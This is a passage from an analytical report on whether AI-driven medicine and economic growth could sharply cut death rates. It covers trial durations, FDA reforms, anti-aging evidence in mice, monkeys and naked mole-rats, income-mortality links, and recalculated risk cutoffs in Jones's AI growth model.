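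SELECT supports the first part of this argument. If semaglutide had halved the risk, a trial of 5,000 patients could have completed recruitment in under nine months at SELECT's pace and finished about a year and a half after it began. That would have saved more than three years in phase 3 alone.

The vaccine case is weaker support for it, because frequent infections and government money would have made the trial quick even if the vaccine had been much less effective. Two months would also have been too short for the safety checks, because the FDA wanted at least half of the volunteers observed for two months after their last dose, and the two doses were three weeks apart.

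Safety doesn't become easier to check when a drug works better. In a trial of 5,000 people, 2,500 would receive the drug, and a side effect that affects one patient in 10,000 would have only a 22% chance of appearing even once. Harm that takes five years to develop wouldn't show up in an 18-month trial. Regulators might reasonably accept these risks for a drug that cures a fatal cancer. They would probably be less willing to accept them for a treatment for aging, which healthy people might take for decades.

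Teslo (2026), in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*, replies to Amodei that a drug's chance of working is separate from the speed of its trial. Teslo's main example is osteoporosis, a disease that weakens bones. Because experiments on rats predict well which drugs will work, about 84% of phase 3 osteoporosis trials succeed, compared with 58% for all diseases. But fractures are rare and unpredictable, so these trials typically follow 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years and cost between $500 million and $1 billion. Only two osteoporosis drugs are still in late-stage development.

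This is a strong reply to the idea that a higher success rate would shorten trials, but a weaker one to Amodei's original point about large effects. A drug that prevented nearly all fractures would need far fewer trial patients than one that was certain to work but prevented only some of them. Teslo's other objection applies to both arguments. To design drugs that work that well, AI would need much more data from humans, and most of that data has to come from early trials. Better AI and faster trials would then depend on each other. Amodei does allow for several rounds of testing, and hopes that AI will develop cell and animal models, or simulations, that predict human results more accurately.

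### Trials that count deaths

Suppose 10,000 Americans aged 70 join a trial and half receive a treatment that immediately halves their risk of dying. About 1.8% of 70-year-olds die each year, so the 88 deaths needed to show the benefit would occur within eight months. Once an AI treatment as powerful as the one in Jones's model reached a large trial, the trial could therefore quickly show that it saves lives.

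A treatment that made people age at half speed would take much longer to prove, because its benefit builds up gradually. The death rate would be about 4% lower after one year and 20% lower after five. In the same trial of 10,000 people, researchers would need to wait about seven years for the same 90% chance of a clear result. Yet this treatment would eventually add far more years of life than halving death rates. A trial that started with 50-year-olds would take longer still, because so few people die at that age.

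Teslo calls aging the most extreme case of a disease whose outcomes take too long to measure. Companies avoid such diseases. Teslo cites a 2015 study of cancer research, which estimated that bringing a treatment to market a year sooner raises investment in it by 7% to 23%. If AI made drugs better without making trials faster, investment would shift toward diseases whose outcomes can be measured quickly.

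### Changing the rules

A surrogate endpoint is an early measurement, such as tumor size or cholesterol, that stands in for what patients care about. Regulators accept surrogates in about 92% of approvals for blood cancers but only about half of those for solid tumors. According to the study Teslo cites, blood cancers attracted 112% more private investment. Getting regulators to accept a new surrogate can take years. It took 12 years for bone density in osteoporosis trials, which Teslo blames on scattered data, weak funding and a slow approval process rather than on the science.

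A treatment can also improve a surrogate without saving lives. In the 1980s, doctors gave drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats to people who had survived heart attacks, expecting to prevent deaths. When researchers ran a trial that counted deaths, they found that two of these drugs increased them. Researchers don't yet have an accepted surrogate biomarker for aging.

Recent American reforms mostly speed up the beginning and end of the process. In June 2025, the FDA announced vouchers meant to cut its final review from 10–12 months to 1–2 months for drugs it considers national priorities. In June 2026, the FDA's *Accelerating and Modernizing Early and Late-Stage Clinical Development* (2026) set out actions covering the stages from the application to begin human tests through the final large trials. RAPS's *HHS and FDA propose clinical trial reforms to expedite drug development* describes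 one of these actions, a pilot in which outside research institutions help companies develop and review the plans for a drug's first human trial.

The FDA formally launched the pilot in September as part of "Operation Trialblazer" (Wu, 2026, *FDA launches pilot program to speed up early US drug research*). A month later, the agency added a new framework for reviewing drugs for rare diseases (Jensen, 2026, *FDA ‘reset’ continues with new plan for reviewing rare disease drugs*).

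These changes could help many companies, but they leave most of the ten years unchanged. In *HHS plan to speed drug research won’t remove ‘self-inflicted’ delays*, Bilodeau (2026) questioned whether Operation Trialblazer would be enough for the United States to catch up with China. Teslo favors the Australian system, in which an ethics committee approves most early trials and researchers only have to notify the national regulator. People in the industry told Teslo that Australian sites can start giving patients a drug in about half the time American sites take. Starting early trials faster would be especially useful for supplying AI with human data, but it wouldn't shorten a phase 3 trial.

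Combining phases would save more time. *Financing drug development via adaptive platform trials* estimates that a combined phase 2 and 3 takes 37 months in a platform trial, which tests several drugs for one disease within a shared structure. Running the two phases one after the other typically takes 6.7 years, so combining them would save 3.6 years, almost as much as the four years saved by instant discovery in the table above. Together, the two changes could cut the time from idea to approved drug from 14.5 years to about seven.

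Seven years would fit within the five to ten that Amodei allows for his forecast. But the 37 months come from a trial for ALS, which disables people so quickly that 160 patients per drug and six months of follow-up were enough. Trials of treatments that prevent deaths years later would save much less time this way.

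## Whether aging itself can be slowed

Nobody has yet shown that a treatment slows aging in people. In mice, the best-tested drug typically lengthens life by 10% to 25%. The same percentage gain in people would add about 8 to 20 years. That is at least as much as halving every death rate would add, but far less than the doubling of lifespan that Amodei forecasts.

### What aging is

Aging involves several kinds of damage at once. *Translatability of life-extending pharmacological treatments between different species* (Burdusel, Coman and colleagues, 2024) lists the main ones in mammals. DNA becomes less stable, and telomeres, the protective caps on chromosomes, get shorter. The chemical marks that control which genes are active change. Cells get worse at clearing away faulty proteins, responding to nutrients and producing energy. As this damage builds up, organs work less well and the risk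 of most major diseases rises.

Doctors would probably have to treat several of these processes together, because they make one another worse and any of them can eventually be fatal.

Some researchers hope to find a few switches that control many of these processes. The best-studied candidate is mTOR, a protein that makes cells grow when food is plentiful. The drug rapamycin, which doctors give transplant patients to prevent organ rejection, blocks mTOR.

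### Drugs that lengthen the lives of mice

The US National Institute on Aging runs the Interventions Testing Program, which gives each candidate drug to genetically varied mice at three laboratories, so results are less likely to depend on one strain of mouse or one laboratory's conditions. According to *Dynamics of genetic and somatic trade-offs in ageing and mortality*, the program has tested 62 drugs, and about a quarter lengthened the mice's lives, mostly in males.

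Rapamycin extends lifespan in both male and female mice. In 2009, the program reported that it raised median lifespan by about 9% in males and 13% in females, even though the mice started taking it at 20 months old, roughly equivalent to age 60 in a person. *Bench to bedside* (Lamming, 2026) reviews the many experiments since then. When mice took a higher dose from nine months old, the gains were 23% for males and 26% for females.

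Combining rapamycin with other drugs has had mixed results. Rapamycin with the diabetes drug metformin lengthened life by up to 26%, but *Rapamycin-mediated mouse lifespan extension* notes that this was not significantly better than rapamycin alone. The cancer drug trametinib seems to add more. In a 2025 study, rapamycin alone lengthened life by about 17% in both sexes, while the two drugs together lengthened it by 27% in males and 35% in females. Trametinib blocks a different growth pathway from rapamycin, so this is some evidence for treating several processes at once.

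Some of the most impressive results come from unusually short-lived mice. The largest lifespan gain for rapamycin alone in Lamming's review, 43%, comes from a study in which untreated males lived only 509 days, compared with about 800 in the testing program, so the drug may have been making up for poor health.

*Rapamycin, Not Metformin, Mirrors Dietary Restriction-Driven Lifespan Extension in Vertebrates* (Ivimey-Cook, Sultanova and Maklakov, 2025) pooled 911 results from 167 papers, most of them on mice. On average, rapamycin lengthened life by about 24% and dietary restriction by about 19%, while metformin's effect was too small to distinguish from zero. The researchers then applied a "900-day rule" meant to screen out experiments with short-lived mice. Dietary restriction still had a clear effect, but rapamycin's effect on mean lifespan was no longer statistically significant.

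Another doubt is that these treatments may mainly delay cancer, which kills many laboratory mice. Lamming cites a large study of male mice that concluded rapamycin acted mostly on cancer and left the rate of aging unchanged. *Every-other-day feeding extends lifespan but fails to delay many symptoms of aging* reaches a similar conclusion about fasting, after comparing more than 200 traits. If delaying cancer explains most of the added lifespan in mice, people would benefit much less, since even a complete cure for cancer would add under three years to the average American life. But in other mouse experiments, rapamycin also improved the heart and the immune system, and a reduction in tumors can't easily explain those improvements.

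### Amodei's claim about rats

Amodei writes that existing drugs raise maximum lifespan in rats by 25% to 50% "with limited ill effects". The main published results give little support for this. Only 83 of the 911 results that Ivimey-Cook and colleagues collected came from rats. *The goal of geroscience is life extension*, an article that strongly favors rapamycin, reports that the supplement resveratrol did not lengthen rats' lives.

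The evidence from mice is much better, but the gains in maximum lifespan are below Amodei's range. Rapamycin raised maximum lifespan by 9% in males and 12% in females when treatment began at 20 months, according to *Sex differences in pharmacological interventions and their effects on lifespan and healthspan*. When treatment began at four months, the gains were 8% in males and 19% in females, according to *Mice Fed Rapamycin Have an Increase in Lifespan*. A study published after Amodei's essay found that rapamycin with trametinib produced gains that reach his range, but in the median lifespan of mice, not the maximum.

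### Calorie restriction in mice and monkeys

Feeding laboratory animals less is the oldest way to make them live longer. In one recent experiment, researchers divided 960 genetically varied female mice among five diets. *Longitudinal fragility phenotyping contributes to the prediction of lifespan and age-associated morbidity* reports that after about two and a half years, 13.5% of the freely fed mice were still alive, compared with 41.1% of those fed 40% fewer calories.

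Two American studies that began in the late 1980s tested whether calorie restriction also works in a long-lived primate, the rhesus monkey. The University of Wisconsin enrolled 76 adult monkeys, and the National Institute on Aging enrolled 121 of all ages. In both studies, half the animals ate roughly 30% less than the others. *Caloric restriction improves health and survival of rhesus monkeys* (Mattison, Colman and colleagues, 2017) compared the results.

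In Wisconsin, monkeys on the normal diet died at 1.87 times the rate of those on the restricted one (95% confidence interval 1.12 to 3.11). The restricted diet raised median lifespan from about 26 years to 28 for males and 30 for females. Eating less cut death rates by 46%, almost as much as in Jones's scenario, but lengthened life by only 8% to 15%. If monkeys had a constant death rate, as people do in Jones's model, the same cut would have lengthened their lives by 87%.

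The NIA study found no significant effect on survival. Mattison and colleagues think differences in feeding explain much of the disagreement. Wisconsin's comparison monkeys could eat as much as they wanted during the day, and sugar made up 45% of their carbohydrates. The NIA's comparison monkeys received measured portions with less than 7% sugar, and they generally weighed less. Six of the 20 males that joined the NIA study in old age lived past age 40, the previous record for the species. The restricted males in that group lived no longer than the others.

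The Wisconsin result may therefore reflect the benefit of not overeating more than it reflects slower aging. But restriction improved health in both studies. Monkeys on the normal diet developed age-related conditions at more than twice the rate of restricted monkeys, both in the Wisconsin study and among those that joined the NIA study young.

### Does the level fall, or the slope?

Calorie restriction and rapamycin seem to change mortality in different ways. *Comparative idiosyncrasies in life extension by reduced mTOR signalling* (Garratt, Nakagawa and Simons, 2016) combined data from 48 studies of rapamycin and genetic changes that also reduce mTOR activity. In mice, these treatments lowered the death rate by about a third but left how fast it rises with age almost unchanged. Calorie restriction slowed that rise by about a quarter.

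Under the Gompertz formula, cutting the human death rate by a third at every age would add about five years to life expectancy. Lowering the slope, which is the exponential rate at which the death rate rises with age, by a quarter from birth would add about 20 years. Calorie restriction therefore looks more promising as a model for a drug, but even if people responded as well as mice do, life expectancy would reach only about 100.

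These estimates are uncertain because the level and slope are hard to separate in small experiments. *Rapamycin-mediated lifespan increase in mice is dose and sex dependent* found that the highest dose lowered the level twentyfold in females but made the slope steeper, and notes that few early deaths can produce this pattern. The effect also depends on the species, as reducing mTOR activity in worms lowers the slope.

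| Treatment | Animals | Gain in median lifespan | What falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rapamycin from 20 months | Mice | 9% in males, 13% in females | Level |
| High-dose rapamycin from 9 months | Mice | 23% in males, 26% in females | Level |
| Rapamycin and trametinib | Mice | 27% in males, 35% in females | Unknown |
| Calorie restriction | Mostly mice | about 19% | Slope |
| Calorie restriction, Wisconsin | Rhesus monkeys | 8% in males, 15% in females | Probably the level |
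| Calorie restriction, NIA | Rhesus monkeys | none detected | Neither |

The Wisconsin entry reads "probably the level" because calorie restriction cut the monkeys' death rates by a similar proportion at all ages, though 76 monkeys are too few to be sure.

### Why the gains tend to shrink in longer-lived species

Resveratrol lengthens the life of yeast by as much as 70%, but *The goal of geroscience is life extension* cites three studies in which it failed to lengthen the lives of mice. Metformin has lengthened the lives of worms by up to 36%, compared with 4% to 6% in two strains of mice. Burdusel and colleagues suggest that complex animals have more overlapping pathways, so when a drug blocks one, others can compensate. Long-lived species may also have evolved better ways to repair damage, which would leave less for a drug to improve.

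There are exceptions. Garratt and colleagues found that reducing mTOR activity lengthened life by similar proportions in yeast, worms, flies and mice. Rapamycin also seems to lengthen life in marmosets, which are small monkeys. Lamming cites preliminary results from a study of 66 marmosets, in which treated animals lived about 15% longer. The largest gain in a primate comes from an experiment with 34 grey mouse lemurs. *Caloric restriction increases lifespan but affects brain integrity* reports that calorie restriction raised their median lifespan from 6.4 years to 9.6 but harmed their brains.

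The rhesus monkey studies took more than 25 years, and some of the animals were still alive when Mattison and colleagues published their comparison. No one has run a similar experiment in people, who live about three times as long as the monkeys.

### Naked mole-rats

Naked mole-rats are African rodents that weigh about as much as a large mouse. A rodent of that size would normally live at most about eight years, but the oldest known naked mole-rat reached 40. Ruby, Smith and Buffenstein (2024), in *Five years later, with double the demographic data*, analyzed records of 6,893 adults and found that the animals' death rate didn't rise with age. They estimate that more than half of naked mole-rats that reach adulthood would still be alive at 35.

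Although the assumption of a constant death rate fits people badly, it fits naked mole-rats well, so halving the mole-rats' death rate would double their life expectancy.

In *Comment on 'Naked mole-rat mortality rates defy Gompertzian laws'*, Dammann, Scherag and colleagues (2019) criticized an earlier version of this finding because some of the colony's early records were missing. Ruby and colleagues responded by analyzing only the deaths recorded after their first study, and got the same result. Evidence about the oldest animals is still thin, since only ten were under observation at age 31.

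Naked mole-rats are the strongest evidence that a mammal can live for decades with little or no increase in its risk of death. Their ancestors separated from those of other African mole-rats about 26 million years ago, and the two groups now differ in how they repair DNA and protect their telomeres, among other things. Damaraland mole-rats, a related species that lives in similar colonies, do age. Nobody knows which differences matter most, or whether a drug could reproduce them in an adult human.

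### Rapamycin and metformin in people

Trials of rapamycin in people have been too small and short to show whether it lengthens life. The most encouraging results concern the immune system. In people aged 65 and over, six weeks of everolimus, a close relative of rapamycin, improved the response to a flu vaccine. In a later trial, another drug that targets the same protein, mTOR, reduced laboratory-confirmed respiratory infections but not the number of people who fell ill with symptoms.

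Other results are weaker. PEARL, a 48-week trial of weekly rapamycin, found no effect on its main outcome, the amount of fat around the organs. Women on the higher dose gained lean tissue and reported less pain, but the capsules delivered only about a third of the intended dose. In another trial, 40 inactive adults exercised for 13 weeks while taking rapamycin or a placebo. Those on rapamycin did worse on a test of standing up from a chair, and one developed pneumonia.

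Rapamycin can also weaken the immune system and raise blood sugar and cholesterol. These side effects may matter less for laboratory mice, which live in clean cages and rarely develop clogged arteries. Lamming cites an estimate that at least 18,000 people already take the drug in the hope of aging more slowly, but without a comparison group, their experience can't show whether it works. The largest of the new trials in Lamming's review is planned for 194 people, and the longest treatment it describes lasts a year. A trial in 158 pet dogs, which age faster than people, may show sooner whether the drug affects lifespan.

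The survival evidence for metformin comes mostly from people with diabetes. In a 20-year study that Burdusel and colleagues describe, patients on metformin survived slightly better than people without diabetes for the first three years but worse after five. Diabetes probably caused much of the later difference, so the study provides little evidence about how metformin would affect healthy people.

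### Partial reprogramming

Researchers use partial reprogramming to try to make old cells young again. Shinya Yamanaka won a Nobel Prize in 2012 for showing that four genes can turn an adult cell back into one like those in an embryo. In the partial version, researchers usually leave out one of the four, which can cause cancer, and try to stop the process before the cell loses its identity as, for example, a nerve cell or a skin cell.

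In a 2020 mouse study, the other three genes restored vision and doubled the number of optic nerve cells that survived. The American company Life Biosciences has since used this approach to develop ER-100, a treatment for glaucoma, an eye disease that damages the optic nerve. Doctors inject the genes into the eye, and patients take an antibiotic that switches them on. According to National Geographic's *Are We on the Brink of Ending Aging?* (2026), the first patient received an injection in April 2026. The trial will include 12 people with glaucoma, may last up to five years, and is designed to test only safety.

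In October, the company reported that it had treated three people. The treatment appeared safe, and two of them showed early signs of better vision, according to *Eye Cells May Have Been Rejuvenated for the First Time in People* (Park, 2026). With only three patients, these results could easily be due to chance.

The main danger of reprogramming is that some cells could revert too far and form tumors. Huxiu's *全球首例人体内细胞重编程抗衰老疗法开始临床试验，治疗青光眼* (2026) reports criticism that the company started human trials without publishing peer-reviewed results in primates. Matt Kaeberlein, a professor who studies aging, sees great potential in reprogramming but thinks disastrous side effects are quite likely at this early stage. The eye is a relatively safe place to start because the treatment doesn't spread far from it. The company is treating one disease at a time and regards whole-body rejuvenation as a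 distant goal.

Of the treatments in human trials, partial reprogramming is the closest to what Bostrom's model assumes. If it worked throughout the body, doctors could in principle repeat it every few years to keep the risk of death from rising with age. Mouse experiments on the optic nerve fall far short of showing this. People die when their hearts, lungs, brains and blood vessels fail, and doctors would have to treat all of these without causing cancer.

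### Measuring aging without waiting for deaths

Amodei suggests that the most important need may be reliable biomarkers of aging, which trials could use as surrogate endpoints instead of counting deaths. The best-known candidates are epigenetic clocks, which estimate age from chemical marks on DNA.

Amodei adds that the biomarkers must be "non-Goodhart-able". Under Goodhart's law, a measure becomes less reliable once people try to improve it directly. Gray hair is a good sign of age, for example, but dyeing it doesn't make anyone live longer. This is a serious problem for reprogramming, which works by resetting the same kind of marks that the clocks measure, so a treated cell could look young on the clock without working any better.

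Epigenetic clocks do not track survival in some animals. Naked mole-rats age according to these clocks, but their death rate stays flat as they get older. Ivimey-Cook and colleagues note that rapamycin has shown no effect on epigenetic aging in marmosets, although preliminary results suggest that it lengthens their lives.

To confirm that a biomarker works, researchers would need to show that treatments which improve it also make people live longer. This is difficult because no treatment is yet known to slow human aging. In the first convincing trial, researchers will probably have to count deaths or serious illnesses. Only later trials could use the biomarker instead and finish sooner.

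### Skeptics, optimists and the contribution of AI

Skeptics point out that past progress has hardly affected the longest human lives. *Extending maximal human lifespan*, a textbook chapter, notes that median lifespan has risen by about 50 years over the past two centuries while the maximum has stayed at about 120. They can add that drugs that work in simpler animals often do little in mice, and that the ones that work in mice may mostly delay cancer.

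Optimists answer that naked mole-rats and some tortoises show slow aging is possible, and that drugs given to mice show people can alter how long a mammal lives. In an essay, Coey (2026) adds that AI seems well suited to "messy" biological problems with many interacting parts and no simple laws, citing AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. But Coey also expects longer lives to be very expensive to achieve, and says scientists are far from knowing how to make people age like naked mole-rats.

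AlphaFold is an imperfect precedent for using AI to slow aging. It learned from a large collection of protein structures that scientists had already measured, and researchers could check its predictions against new ones. No similar collection shows how thousands of treatments changed human lifespan, and building one would take decades. AI could still help by choosing better experiments and running many at once, but a lifespan study in mice takes two to three years, so only three or four can be done in sequence in a decade.

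So far, AI has mostly supplied tools for aging research. Researchers use machine learning to build epigenetic clocks, and Insilico favored proteins linked to aging in the search that led to its lung drug, rentosertib. In 2025, OpenAI and the longevity company Retro Biosciences reported that an AI model had redesigned two of Yamanaka's reprogramming proteins. In laboratory cells, the new versions raised markers of reprogramming more than fiftyfold. This could make cells easier to rejuvenate, but the companies would still have to show that treated animals live longer.

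## Lower mortality through higher incomes

AI could lower death rates by making people richer, even without new medicine. The effect would probably be small in a rich country. Ten years of growth at 10% instead of 2% would add at most about two years to the life of a 40-year-old American, while halving every death rate would add seven.

### The Preston curve

In 1975, Samuel Preston plotted countries' life expectancy against their national income per person. The resulting curve, now called the Preston curve, climbs steeply among poor countries and flattens among rich ones. *Patterns in the relationship between life expectancy and gross domestic product* compares its shape to a logarithmic curve. If the match were exact, each doubling of income would go with the same gain in life expectancy at every income level.

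The curve relating life expectancy to income also moves upward over time. According to VoxEU, life expectancy in a typical country rose more between 1960 and 2010 than the 1960 curve would predict from the country's income growth. Preston suggested that income caused the movement along the curve, while technical progress might have caused the upward shift.

Preston later estimated the size of this shift, using data on 36 countries around 1940 and 120 around 1970. According to *Mortality and development revisited*, life expectancy in poorer countries rose over those 30 years by 8.8 years more than gains in income, literacy and nutrition could explain. Halving every death rate in the United States today would add slightly less to life expectancy there. *Disease and Development* (2009) attributes most of the fall in poorer countries' death rates after 1940 to new technologies and practices that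 spread quickly around the world.

Economic growth from AI would move countries along the curve relating health to income, while medical discoveries would shift the curve. Poor countries have much more to gain from growth because they are on the steep part of the curve and higher incomes would help them pay for treatments that rich countries already use. Cutler, Deaton and Lleras-Muney (2006) found that, outside the rich countries, average health is strongly correlated with income.

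Some countries have a much higher or lower life expectancy than their income predicts. American life expectancy was lower than expected for such a rich country in every year from 2014 to 2018, according to *Why do some countries do better or worse in life expectancy relative*. In Ethiopia and Brazil, it was higher than expected throughout that period.

### Does higher income cause better health?

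The correlation between income and life expectancy in the Preston curve doesn't by itself show that higher income lowers mortality. Healthy people can work harder and earn more, so better health may cause higher income. Something else, such as a competent government, may also improve both.

Pritchett and Summers (1996), in *Wealthier is Healthier*, tried to isolate the effect of income on health. They used influences on a country's economic growth that should affect health only by changing income (instrumental variables). If health improves when these influences raise income, income is probably the cause. They found that in developing countries, a 10% rise in income eventually lowers infant and child mortality by about 2% to 4%. By their estimate, weak economies in the 1980s caused more than half a million child deaths in 1990 alone.

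Their method is valid only if the chosen influences affect children's health solely through income, which is hard to verify. Other researchers have questioned whether income has such a large effect. *Education and Health* points out that Preston was careful to describe an association, while later authors, including Pritchett and Summers, treated it as causal. Education is one rival explanation. In Preston's later work, a literacy rate 10 percentage points higher was associated with about two more years of life expectancy.

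*Global Patterns of Income and Health* argues that economic growth doesn't automatically improve health unless other conditions are right. Countries with faster growth have had larger percentage falls in infant and child mortality, but the correlation disappears when the falls are measured in deaths per 1,000 children. The two measures can rank the same falls differently. A fall from 200 deaths per 1,000 to 150 is a smaller percentage than a fall from 20 to 10 (25% rather than 50%), but it prevents five times as many deaths per 1,000 children.

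By contrast, Pritchett and Viarengo (2010) examined more than a century of data and found no sign that the strong relationship between national income and life expectancy was breaking down. But such a correlation can last even if income is not the main cause of longer lives. The 2% to 4% estimate is therefore plausible but uncertain for poor countries, and it applies only to children.

### Rich and poor Americans

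Income and length of life are also closely linked within the United States. Chetty, Stepner and colleagues (2016), in *The Association Between Income and Life Expectancy in the United States, 2001-2014*, combined 1.4 billion annual tax records with death records to estimate how long 40-year-olds at each income level would live:

| | Poorest 1% | Richest 1% | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 72.7 | 87.3 | 14.6 years |
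| Women | 78.8 | 88.9 | 10.1 years |

The gap for men is about twice what halving every death rate would add to life expectancy at age 40. If money alone explained the gap, making everyone rich would greatly reduce death rates.

However, illness also makes people poor. Chetty and colleagues reduced this problem by using people's income from two years earlier, or from age 61 for those aged 63 and over. This helps with people who stop working shortly before they die, but not with those whose poor health has kept their earnings low for decades. Richer people also tend to have more education and to smoke less.

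Life expectancy varies widely by place, even among people with similar incomes. In the poorest quarter of the population, 40-year-old men could expect to live to 79.5 in New York, compared with 74.2 in Gary, Indiana. Poor people generally lived longer in places where fewer of them smoked, but their life expectancy had no significant correlation with access to medical care. These comparisons don't prove what causes the differences, but they suggest that poor people could live several years longer without becoming richer.

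Recent gains in life expectancy have also gone mainly to the rich. Between 2001 and 2014, life expectancy in the top 5% by income rose by 2.3 years for men and 2.9 for women. In the bottom 5%, it rose by about four months for men and two weeks for women. Chetty and colleagues compared the richest and poorest quarters and found that faster income growth at the top didn't explain the difference in gains.

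*The rising income gradient in life expectancy in Sweden over six decades* reports that life expectancy at a given income rose most clearly among people with high incomes, especially men, and attributes this to factors such as better medicine or healthier habits. If new treatments from AI reached the rich first, average death rates would fall more slowly than the treatments' trial results suggested.

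### Why death rates fall in recessions

Higher incomes do not always improve health. In the United States, death rates fell during the Great Recession of 2007 to 2009. *Lives versus Livelihoods* (Finkelstein, Notowidigdo and colleagues, 2025) compared areas where unemployment rose sharply with areas where it rose less. Each additional percentage point of unemployment lowered an area's age-adjusted death rate by about 0.5%.

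Unemployment rose by 4.6 percentage points nationally during the recession, which implies a 2.3% fall in the death rate. The effect lasted at least ten years, although the later estimates are less precise. It gave about one in 25 people aged 55 an extra year of life. Of more than 300 experts the researchers surveyed, half predicted that the recession would raise mortality and only 27% predicted a fall.

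Cleaner air seems to be an important reason mortality fell. Pollution fell most where the recession was deepest, and that drop could account for at least a fifth of the fall in mortality, and possibly all of it. About three-quarters of the people whose deaths the recession prevented were 65 or older, and most people that age had no job to lose. Death rates also fell immediately, whereas the benefits of quitting smoking or exercising more would have built up over time.

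People may have moved away from the worst-hit areas, which could make death rates there look lower than they were. When the researchers followed older people according to where they had lived in 2003, the effect of each percentage point of unemployment on death rates shrank from 0.51% to 0.37%. Their method also can't detect harm that affected the whole country equally, such as stress from the stock market crash.

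These findings are consistent with poverty harming health. Finkelstein and colleagues cite evidence that losing a job raises a person's own risk of death, and a study of almost three dozen countries over 200 years that linked large recessions to higher mortality. But the effect of growth on health depends partly on how the growth happens. If AI raised output by burning much more fuel near cities, the pollution could offset some of the benefit of higher incomes. The effect would probably be modest, since a permanent 2.3% change in death rates alters American life expectancy by only about three months.

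### Why richer societies spend more on health

Higher incomes also let people buy more health care. Hall and Jones argue in *The Value of Life and the Rise in Health Spending* (2007) that a society should spend a growing share of its income on health as it gets richer. Jones later wrote *The A.I. Dilemma*.

In the simplest version of their model, a society divides its income between health care, h, and everything else, c. Health care determines how many years people live, f(h), and other consumption determines how good each year is, u(c). The society chooses the split that makes f(h) × u(c) as large as possible, which gives

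h/c = (% gain in length of life from 1% more h) / (% gain in quality of life from 1% more c)

As people get richer, extra consumption matters less. With the values from Jones's AI model and a gamma of 2, 1% more consumption raises the value of a year of life by 0.17% today, but by only 0.08% once consumption has doubled. If 1% more health spending always lengthens life by 0.03%, the best share of income to spend on health rises from 15% to 28%.

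This result depends on how many years of life the extra spending adds. If the gain from 1% more health spending fell to 0.015% over the same period, the best share would be only 16%. Hall and Jones note that if nobody could live beyond 100, health spending would eventually stop rising.

Their full model estimates these returns from American data for 1950 to 2000, assuming that technology and health spending caused two-thirds of the fall in mortality. The returns are much lower in old age:

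| | Young children and the middle-aged | The oldest people |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in death rate from doubling health spending | 16% to 24% | 3% |
| Increase in spending needed to halve the death rate | 6 to 16 times | about 15 million times |

These figures are calculated from the paper's estimates and exclude deaths from accidents and homicide. The last figure is far outside what the data can support, but it does show that more of the same medicine wouldn't halve death rates among the very old. Saving a year of life also costs more at older ages. In 2000, it cost about $39,000 for people in their early fifties and $379,000 for those in their early nineties.

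In most versions of the model, the best share of GDP to spend on health exceeds 30% by 2050, and across all versions it ranges from 23% to 45%. Even with the share of income spent on health doubled, life expectancy reaches only about 81.5 years, almost the same as Social Security's central projection for that year.

Actual health spending has risen more slowly than would be optimal in the model. It had passed 17% of American GDP by 2013 (NBER Reporter 2013) and has hardly risen since. Hall and Jones acknowledge that within the United States, health spending rises less than proportionally with people's income. They suggest that insurance may hide the true pattern by limiting people's choices.

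One argument made in 2026 is that AI could revive their prediction. People spend heavily on a problem only if they value the solution, it isn't cheap, and more money helps achieve it. Spending currently does little to slow aging. If AI made slowing aging possible but very expensive, people might devote a large and growing share of their income to it. That share could approach 100% if each increase in spending kept buying enough extra years of life.

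This is a reasonable account of what people would do with such a treatment, but it assumes that AI has already found one. Higher incomes would then determine how many people could afford it. Without a new treatment, the model predicts that people would spend much more but live only slightly longer.

### Ten years of faster growth

If incomes grow by 10% a year, they are 2.6 times as high after ten years, compared with 1.2 times as high if they grow by 2% a year. The faster growth therefore makes people about 2.1 times as rich as they would otherwise have been.

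Figures from Chetty and colleagues give a rough upper limit on the benefit for a rich country. An income increase of about 40%, whether from $14,000 to $20,000 a year or from $161,000 to $224,000, was associated with 0.7 to 0.9 extra years of life. A 2.1-fold increase is just over two increases of that size, so it would add 1.5 to 2.1 years.

Richer people would gain less. An almost ninefold increase in income, from $224,000 to $1.95 million, was also associated with only 0.7 to 0.9 more years of life. At that rate, a 2.1-fold increase would add three or four months. If most of the income from AI went to people who were already rich, the average gain would be closer to those three or four months.

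Pritchett and Summers's estimate implies that a 2.1-fold increase in a poor country's income would eventually lower child mortality by 14% to 26%. If 6% of children die before the age of five and those who survive typically live to about 65, preventing that share of child deaths would raise life expectancy by half a year to one year. If adult death rates also fell by the same percentage, the total gain would be roughly two to four years.

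| | Gain from ten years of 10% growth instead of 2% | Gain from halving every death rate |
|---|---|---|
| 40-year-old American, most incomes | 1.5 to 2.1 years | 7 years |
| 40-year-old American, over $224,000 a year | 3 to 4 months | about 7 years |
| Newborn in a poor country, counting only fewer child deaths | 0.5 to 1 year | about 10 years |
| Newborn in a poor country, if adults benefit equally | 2 to 4 years | about 10 years |

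The American figures are probably too high because they treat the whole link between income and survival as an effect of money. But they could be too low in one respect, because a richer country can also spend more on public services that benefit everyone. Chetty and colleagues found that poor people lived longer in areas with higher government spending, although this too is only a correlation.

Faster, longer-lasting growth would narrow the difference, especially in poor countries. At 10% annual growth, incomes would rise enough to halve child mortality in 18 to 36 years, compared with about 90 to 175 years at 2%. A 40-year-old American's income would have to rise at least 13-fold to add seven years of life. That would raise the typical working-age household's income from about $61,000 a year to around $800,000, well into the range where extra money seems to add very little life.

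Jones's AI model includes none of these effects because it sets economic growth and the death rate separately. Jones says that longer lives become more valuable as people get richer, but people in the model can't use their wealth to buy better health. Growth of 10% alone is therefore no reason to expect the death rate to halve. Based on the American figures above, ten years of such growth would lower death rates by at most 15% to 20%, and new medicine would have to provide the rest of the reduction.

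## How the risk cutoffs change with smaller or later gains

Halving every American death rate would raise life expectancy by about 9%. With a gain of that size, the risk cutoff in Jones's growth model falls from 29% to about 9%. If the gain also came 30 years late, the cutoff would be about 7%, not far above the 4.9% that faster growth alone justifies. The recomputed cutoffs in this section are illustrative calculations, not published results.

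### The three assumptions side by side

| | Jones | Bostrom | Amodei |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed change | Death rate halves, from 1% to 0.5% a year | Death rate falls 35-fold, from 1 in 40 to 1 in 1,400 a year | Lifespan doubles, to about 150 years |
| Start | The day society uses the AI | The day of the launch | 5 to 10 years after powerful AI arrives |
| People covered | Everyone alive, and everyone born later | Everyone alive today | People in general |
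| Evidence offered | Early uses of AI in medicine, and the argument that rapid innovation would include medicine | The argument that superintelligence would greatly speed up medicine | The 20th-century rise in life expectancy, drugs that lengthen rats' lives, and an estimate that AI would speed up biology tenfold |

Halving the death rate in Jones's model doubles life expectancy, so the 29% cutoff fits Amodei's forecast of a doubled lifespan much better than it fits a halving of actual death rates. This assumes the doubling happens at once.

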